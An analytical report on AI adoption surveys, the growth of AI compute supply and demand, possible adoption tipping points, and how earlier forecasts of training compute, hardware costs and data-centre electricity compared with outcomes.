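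Estimates for work and business vary enormously with what the survey counts.

| What the survey counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 2026 Q2 | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 2026 Q2 | 39% |
| Workers who use it for their job daily | November 2025 | 12% |
| Working hours in which people use it | 2026 Q2 | 6% |
| Firms that use AI in any business function | December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% |
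| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers at firms that use AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |

Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, attributes the gap between 18% of firms and 78% of the workforce mainly to sampling, because large firms adopt AI more often and employ most people. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that weighting the Census Bureau's 18% by employment raises it only to 32%, which closes about a quarter of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from who answers the surveys and what they count as use. Allen notes that senior executives may feel pressure to report that their companies use AI.

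Changing a survey question can also create what looks like a tipping point. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and about 10% said yes. It then asked about use in any business function, and about 18% said yes, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Joining the two series would make adoption appear to nearly double within months. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that use under the new wording stayed between 17% and 20% until May 2026.

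The old series also led to a false alarm about falling adoption. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that the employment-weighted share had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, and concluded that demand looked "surprisingly flimsy". But Bick and colleagues' *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* shows workers' use rising from 40.7% in the last quarter of 2025 to 45.2% two quarters later.

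Firms don't expect AI adoption to take off. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that, on net, only 4% of firms expect to start using AI over the next three years. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows that use in August 2026 rose steadily with firm size, from about a fifth of the smallest firms to over a third of the largest, so firms don't split into groups with very high and very low adoption.

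These figures count anyone who uses AI at all, and most people still use it lightly. St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of working hours in which people use generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in mid-2026. That share grew roughly 28% a year, while new computing capacity grew about 2.5-fold a year. The number of users, or even the hours they spend using AI, is therefore a poor guide to how much computing they will need.

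### Shortage and the volume of use

The amount of text that AI systems process has grown much faster than the number of users. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand appeared to be growing about tenfold. The tenfold rate is based on the number of tokens Google processed and on an estimate for all providers by the research group Exponential View.

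It is less clear whether demand had already overtaken supply. Epoch AI calculated that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce between 0.5 and 20 billion output tokens per second, depending mostly on the length of the requests. It estimated demand at 0.2 to 4 billion. The high estimate of demand assumes that each of the about 14 million software engineers who use AI daily would use as many tokens as $300 a day buys on a cheap open model. Apple reportedly allows some engineers to spend that much. At that level of demand, the chips could handle short requests easily but not the longest ones.

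The tenfold rate doesn't measure demand directly, because Google and other providers can count only the tokens they actually process. Those tokens can outgrow hardware only if operators keep their chips busier, take chips from other work, or use models that need less computing per token. The third explanation could account for most of the difference. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or about 3.3-fold a year. Cheaper hardware explains about 1.5-fold of that and is already part of the 3.4-fold growth in supply. The remaining 2.2-fold would raise the growth in tokens to

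3.4 × 2.2 = 7.5

times a year, not far below ten. This is a rough check, since prices also depend on profit margins and the periods don't match.

During a shortage, recorded use follows supply and can hide the shape of demand. In this hypothetical example, supply grows 3.4-fold a year. Demand either grows fivefold every year or passes a tipping point in Year 2 and then nearly levels off.

| Year | Supply | Steady demand | Use with steady demand | Tipping demand | Use with tipping demand |
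|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 60 | 34 | 400 | 34 |
| 3 | 116 | 300 | 116 | 500 | 116 |
| 4 | 393 | 1,500 | 393 | 550 | 393 |
| 5 | 1,336 | 7,500 | 1,336 | 580 | 580 |

Use is identical for four years, even though demand has a different shape. The difference appears only when supply catches up with demand, and by then companies may have ordered far too many chips. Until then, prices, waiting times and usage limits are better evidence of demand than the volume of use. Anthropic, for example, has reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use its models at other times. This shows that demand exceeded supply at peak hours, but not by how much.

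Cheaper use can also increase the total amount of computing that people want, which economists call the rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were raising Britain's consumption of coal. If the price of a token falls by a factor d because it takes less computing, and the price elasticity of demand is ε, then

tokens used grow by a factor of d^ε, and computing used by d^(ε − 1)

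Greater efficiency raises total demand for chips only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. Suppose the computing needed per token halves. With an elasticity of 1.5, people use 2.8 times as many tokens and 1.4 times as much computing. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use 1.4 times as many tokens and 29% less computing.

If the tenfold yearly growth in tokens came entirely from prices falling 3.3-fold a year, the elasticity would be about 1.9. The true value is probably lower, because models also became more useful, which would have increased token use even at the old price. A strong rebound can make use grow very quickly without a threshold. Unlike growth past a tipping point, this growth reverses when prices rise.

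### Two possible tipping points

ChatGPT's launch is the most obvious candidate for a tipping point, because additions to computing capacity grew about sixfold in the following year. Granovetter's model is a plausible explanation, since a few large cloud companies buy most of the chips and each may have invested partly because its rivals did.

A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed what customers would pay for just as Nvidia began selling a much faster chip. Each cloud company could have responded to its own customers, regardless of what its rivals did. AI computing was already growing quickly before the surge, so those years don't look like a stall below a threshold. The slower growth after 2023 fits a one-time jump in demand at least as well as a tipping point. Spending has kept rising since the surge, so nobody knows whether the higher level would survive a shock.

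The spread of AI agents in 2026 is the second candidate. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year at that rate, so the rate can't continue for long. These researchers are also among the world's most intensive users, and they don't pay those prices.

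Agents had spread much less among ordinary businesses. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 the share of organisations deploying them was in single digits for nearly every business function. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey in which 86% of small-business owners used AI, but only 18% used agents. Both figures may be high for small businesses in general, because all the owners surveyed had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme.

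Better models could explain a rapid rise in agent use even if users don't influence one another. Suppose an agent must get all 50 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes the task 8% of the time, but at 99% it finishes 61% of the time. A modest gain in reliability can therefore make an agent useful, and many companies may then adopt it at once. Adoption would rise because the technology had passed a threshold in capability, whereas a tipping point requires a threshold in the number of users.

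Agents could still acquire increasing returns, for example if software companies redesign their products for agents, making agents more useful to everyone else. Companies that reorganise their work around agents would also find it costly to go back. A lasting rise in the price of agents would test whether adoption has a tipping point. If use fell roughly in line with the price rise, cheap access and better models would be enough to explain the growth. If companies kept using agents heavily at prices that would have put them off at the start, that would be the first real evidence of a tipping point.

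## How earlier forecasts turned out

Analysts have forecast the growth of AI computing since 2018 and the electricity use of the internet since the 1990s. Many of these forecasts were for dates that have passed or are close enough to check.

### Training runs growing tenfold a year

The best-known early trend comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which estimated the computing used to train 15 well-known AI systems. It found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold growth a year. OpenAI thought this growth could continue for "several more years" if companies had enough reason to pay for it.

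Training runs fell below the trend line almost at once. OpenAI measured them in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10^15 operations per second for a day. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program at the top of OpenAI's chart, used roughly 1,700 in 2017. The language model GPT-3 used about 3,600 in 2020, when the trend line stood at 20,000. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. The trend line passed that level in late summer 2022 and was 900 times higher by July 2025.

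OpenAI's choice of data caused part of the error. Its trend line covered only fifteen systems and ended on a game-playing program that had used an unusually large amount of computing for its time. Hadshar notes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that later analysis of more systems gave a doubling time of about six months. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that slower rate gives 3.7 × 10^26 operations for July 2025, about a quarter less than Grok 4 used.

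Checking the trend against a budget would also have revealed the problem in 2018. OpenAI estimated that the largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, and concluded that absolute limits were far away. But if computing grows tenfold a year, hardware for the largest run would go from costing $5 million to $1 trillion in a little over five years, or a little over six if a dollar buys 40% more computing each year. Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would quickly become unaffordable.

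Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, put dates on this argument. On the trend, the largest training run at the end of 2021 would have needed about a million petaflop/s-days, which would have cost $450 million at Google's cloud prices of about $450 each. The largest run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if computing per dollar doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already.

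Lohn and Musser made a similar calculation for chips. They estimated that data centres received 35 million accelerators a year, and found that by December 2025 a single model would need every one of them for three years. Their estimate was far too high, as *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) puts production in 2023 at the equivalent of about 3 million H100-sized chips. But they had also calculated that a tenfold error would move their date by only a year.

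These limits meant that growth had to slow soon, but they did not determine how much. Lohn and Musser expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications, and CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, from the same research centre, later suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing. Yet Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training 3.5-fold. If costs kept growing at that rate from $4.6 million in 2020, a common estimate for GPT-3, a training run would not cost as much as US GDP until the early 2030s. The budget limit that ruled out tenfold growth in computing therefore still allowed a decade of fivefold growth.

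Lohn and Musser also proposed a technical limit, which did not hold. They wrote that traffic between processors was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and some experts they cited doubted that developers could spread training over many more chips. Their example of a very large system used 4,480 GPUs. By March 2025, the Colossus supercomputer had 200,000, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

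### Spending and hardware prices

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a model of when developers could afford to train an AI that would transform the economy. She predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. In 2022 a forecasting tournament put similar questions to "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run was $35 million by the end of 2024. Hadshar calculated that their median forecast for the price of computing was a halving every 4.1 years.

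Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, about half of what Cotra forecast. She might still have been right, because she expected the most expensive training run to be for an unreleased model and to cost two to eight times as much as that of any released model. The superforecasters' forecasts were much too low. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, at an estimated cost of around $50 million, before the tournament closed in October 2022, although the public didn't know about it yet.

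Many superforecasters estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor, whereas Cotra asked how much companies would be willing to pay if they thought a transformative model was within reach.

Extrapolating past training costs gave forecasts that differed ninefold depending on which systems were included, and the outcome fell between them. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that costs had grown about 3.1-fold a year across all the systems it studied, but only 1.6-fold a year among the largest. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to July 2026, costs would have risen 43-fold at the first rate and 4.6-fold at the second. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the record cost rose roughly tenfold. The true record may be higher, since developers now publish less about their training runs.

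Cotra also did well on hardware prices, forecasting that they would halve every 2.5 years. That means computing per dollar grows 32% a year, close to the long-run 30–40% at a fixed number format and below the 49% measured since 2023. The superforecasters' answer implies 18%. AI Impacts, a research group, had found that prices fell tenfold every four years for a quarter of a century, and then tenfold every 10 to 16 years. The slower rate means computing per dollar grew 15–26% a year. Cotra saw the same slowdown but gave weight to the longer record, and expected a one-time gain from chips specialised for AI. The comparison is a little unfair to the superforecasters, because their question was about retail prices and left out some gains specific to AI.

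Cotra forecast the growth rate more accurately than the price level. Grok 4's cost works out to about 10^18 operations per dollar. Her original model had 4 × 10^17 for 2025, which was 2.5 times too low. In 2022 she raised it to 3.8 × 10^18, partly because large companies get discounts and keep their chips busier than she had assumed. That was nearly four times too high. The superforecasters' 7 × 10^17 for 2024 was closer. Hadshar, using an estimate of computing per dollar from 2023, had judged that Cotra's revised figure would prove more accurate than her original. Which estimate looks most accurate depends on whether the price covers only the hardware or everything a training run costs.

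Cotra's hardware forecasts were good, but the main conclusion, that transformative AI would arrive around 2050, still held up poorly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to algorithms. Cotra's model and a 2023 successor projected that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's data showed an annual gain of 200%. Growth in the physical computing used for training was closer to the forecasts, at about 3.6-fold a year compared with the 2.8-fold they implied. Part of this gap arose because developers ran training for longer, which the models did not account for.

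### Forecasts from physical and supply limits

In December 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu made the most explicit forecast based on physical limits. They fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that smaller transistors and more processing cores explained almost all the improvement in performance. Transistors can't shrink below roughly the size of an atom, so the model predicted that GPUs would stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic.

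It is too early to judge this forecast, which is for 32-bit speed. It is also less relevant to AI than it seems, because AI developers mostly use numbers with fewer bits. A GB200's 8-bit speed is already five times the top of the predicted range, but this doesn't contradict the forecast.

In August 2024, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which estimated four separate limits on the largest training run possible by 2030.

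| Limit | Main assumption for 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | Text, images and video all usable | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | A minimum time for each training step | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The latency limit exists because data have to pass through a model's layers one after another. A larger model needs more time for each step, so it can complete fewer steps in a run of fixed length, however many chips it uses. Power was the tightest of the four limits. Epoch AI concluded that developers could get around it by spreading training over several sites, and could then reach about 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4.

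The study's starting trend of fourfold growth a year held up at first. The trend runs from GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10^25 operations in March 2023 to 5 × 10^26 in July 2025, which matches Grok 4. Reaching 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030 would now require only threefold growth a year, but developers haven't disclosed enough about later models to show whether growth is that fast.

The power assumption already looks cautious. New Carlisle reached a gigawatt in 2026, and Meta's Hyperion should need more than two gigawatts by early 2028. The chip assumption looks attainable. Even if world capacity grew only 1.8-fold a year from mid-2026, as the IEA's power forecast implies, it would reach about 465 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. The study's central estimate of 100 million for training would be a little over a fifth of that. No one has yet publicly tested the data and latency limits.

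Lead times are another reason to expect slower growth. Epoch AI has argued that a lab could buy up to $1 billion of GPUs in about half a year, but needs two to three years for a site and power plant costing $10–30 billion. This part of the argument has held up reasonably well, since gigawatt sites take about two years to build.

### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

Dean's April 2025 forecast is the most detailed one that can be checked against results. It supplied the hardware figures for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean assumed that each year chips would do 1.35 times as much computing per unit of area and factories would make 1.65 times as much chip area. Together these gave growth of about 2.25-fold a year.

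| | Dean's forecast | Estimate from later data |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2024 (million H100-equivalents) | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Added in 2025 (million) | 11 | 13.5 |
| Stock at the end of 2025 (million) | 18 | 20.2 |
| Stock in mid-2026 (million) | 27 | 33 |
| Power for AI in mid-2026 (gigawatts) | 21 | 37 |
| OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 (million) | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The mid-2026 forecasts are midpoints, on a logarithmic scale, between Dean's year-end figures. The OpenAI forecast uses the 3.4-fold annual growth that Dean expected for the leading lab.

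Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was only 11% too low because two errors partly cancelled. Dean overestimated the starting stock but expected it to grow 2.1-fold in 2025, when it actually tripled. The gap between the forecast and the actual stock had widened by mid-2026. Dean's forecast of 40 million for the end of 2026 is almost certainly too low as well, because two more quarters of sales at the late-2025 level would push the stock above that number.

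The main error came when Dean cut the expected annual growth in advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory capacity from 2-fold to 1.65-fold, to allow for harder manufacturing. In 2025, TSMC's packaging capacity slightly more than doubled, and computing per wafer rose despite any such difficulty. Without the cut, Dean's assumptions give 2 × 1.35 = 2.7-fold growth in new capacity, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for that year.

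Dean was further off on data-centre power, allowing 750 watts per H100-equivalent for 2025, while a typical GB200 site needs about 1,170. Dean also considered a shortage of logic wafers very unlikely before 2028, but TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity was already tight in 2026.

Simple extrapolation over the same period did about as well. Increasing Colossus's 200,000 chips in March 2025 by 2.5 times a year, the growth rate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, gives about 920,000 H100-equivalents for the largest site in November 2026. Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million, up from its earlier estimate of 1.1 million, so the extrapolation was 39% below the current estimate and 16% below the earlier one. The study's own forecast is for June 2030, when the leading system would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts.

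### Electricity

Forecasts of the internet's electricity use have a longer record. In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet used about 8% of American electricity and that half of the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the 8% estimate was about eight times too high, mainly because Huber and Mills had assumed that computers and network equipment drew far more power than they did. By 2010, data centres used about 2% of the country's electricity, and home and office computers added a few per cent at most.

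A simple check would have cast doubt on the forecast. American electricity use was growing by only a few per cent a year, so computers could have accounted for half of it only if other uses had fallen a lot.

In 2015, Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler forecast electricity use to 2030 by projecting the growth of data traffic and subtracting steady gains in efficiency. They expected data centres to use about 3,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, with a best case of about 1,100 and a worst case of about 8,000. In the worst case, all communication technology, including data centres, would use 51% of the world's electricity. The IEA's current forecast for data centres in 2030 is slightly below the best case.

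Eric Masanet and colleagues showed in 2020 why such extrapolations had gone wrong. They counted servers, storage and network equipment, multiplied the counts by the measured power use of each type, and estimated that the world's data centres used 205 terawatt-hours in 2018. That was only slightly more than in 2010, although the data centres did far more computing. Operators had moved work from small server rooms to large, efficient facilities and run more programs on each server.

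Masanet and colleagues warned that those gains couldn't continue at the same pace forever. If electricity use had kept growing at its 2010–2018 rate, it would have reached about 214 terawatt-hours in 2024, but the IEA estimates that it reached 416. The two figures come from different methods, but the flat trend clearly ended. It had depended on efficiency keeping up with demand, and AI made demand grow much faster.

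The IEA's forecasts have been fairly accurate so far over short horizons. In January 2024, it projected that data centres and cryptocurrencies would use between 620 and 1,050 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2026, with a central estimate of just over 800 TWh. If data-centre use grows 17% again in 2026, it will reach about 570 TWh. Adding the 160 TWh that the IEA expected for cryptocurrencies gives 730 TWh, about 9% below the central estimate. The IEA's 2025 forecast of 946 TWh for data centres in 2030 required growth of 15% a year, and use grew 17% in the first year. In 2026, the IEA raised its 2030 forecast by about 6%, to 1,000 TWh.

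### Comparing the errors

| Forecast | Method | Years ahead | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend, largest training run in July 2025 | Extrapolation | 7 | 900 |
| Huber and Mills, computers' share of US electricity | Extrapolation | 10 | 10 or more |
| Andrae and Edler, data-centre electricity in 2030 | Extrapolation with efficiency gains | 15 | 3, against the IEA's current forecast |
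| Cotra, most expensive training run in 2025 | Willingness to pay | 5 | 2 |
| Superforecasters, most expensive training run by 2024 | Judgement | 2 | below 0.7 |
| IEA, electricity for data centres and cryptocurrencies in 2026 | Scenarios based on equipment | 3 | 1.1 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, largest site in November 2026 | Extrapolation | 1.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Dean, world capacity in mid-2026 | Supply limits | 1.2 | 0.8 |

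The largest errors come from extrapolations over seven years or more, but the table can't show how much of the error is due to the method and how much to the horizon. No supply-based forecast of AI hardware is old enough to check at even three years. Electricity forecasts also look better partly because electricity use grows slowly. The IEA's 2025 electricity forecast and Dean's computing capacity forecast both underestimated logarithmic growth by about 15%, which is an error of about 2% a year for electricity and 13% a year for computing capacity.

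Even for a single quantity, how well extending a trend compares with Dean's forecast depends on which trend is used. Dean forecast 27 million H100-equivalents for mid-2026, and the actual figure was 33 million. The total computing power of Nvidia chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and extending that rate from the 6.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 gives 23 million, which is further off than Dean's forecast. Epoch AI's first estimate of growth in chip sales, 3.3-fold a year, gives 40 million, which is too high by about as much as Dean's forecast was too low.

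Limits were most useful for checking forecasts of extremely fast growth. Anyone could have compared OpenAI's trend with the world's spending on hardware, or Huber and Mills's forecast with the size of the electric grid. Extrapolation was more accurate when engineers could work on the supposed limit, such as the traffic between chips or the difficulty of packaging them.

These eight forecasts are also not fully independent. The superforecasters, Dean and the supercomputer study were all too low, as were Lohn and Musser about what would follow the slowdown, and all of them underestimated the same investment boom. If investment had slumped instead, the cautious forecasts would have looked more accurate. Famous forecasts are also unrepresentative, because people remember the striking ones.

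The next clear test is Dean's forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will pass that number around September.
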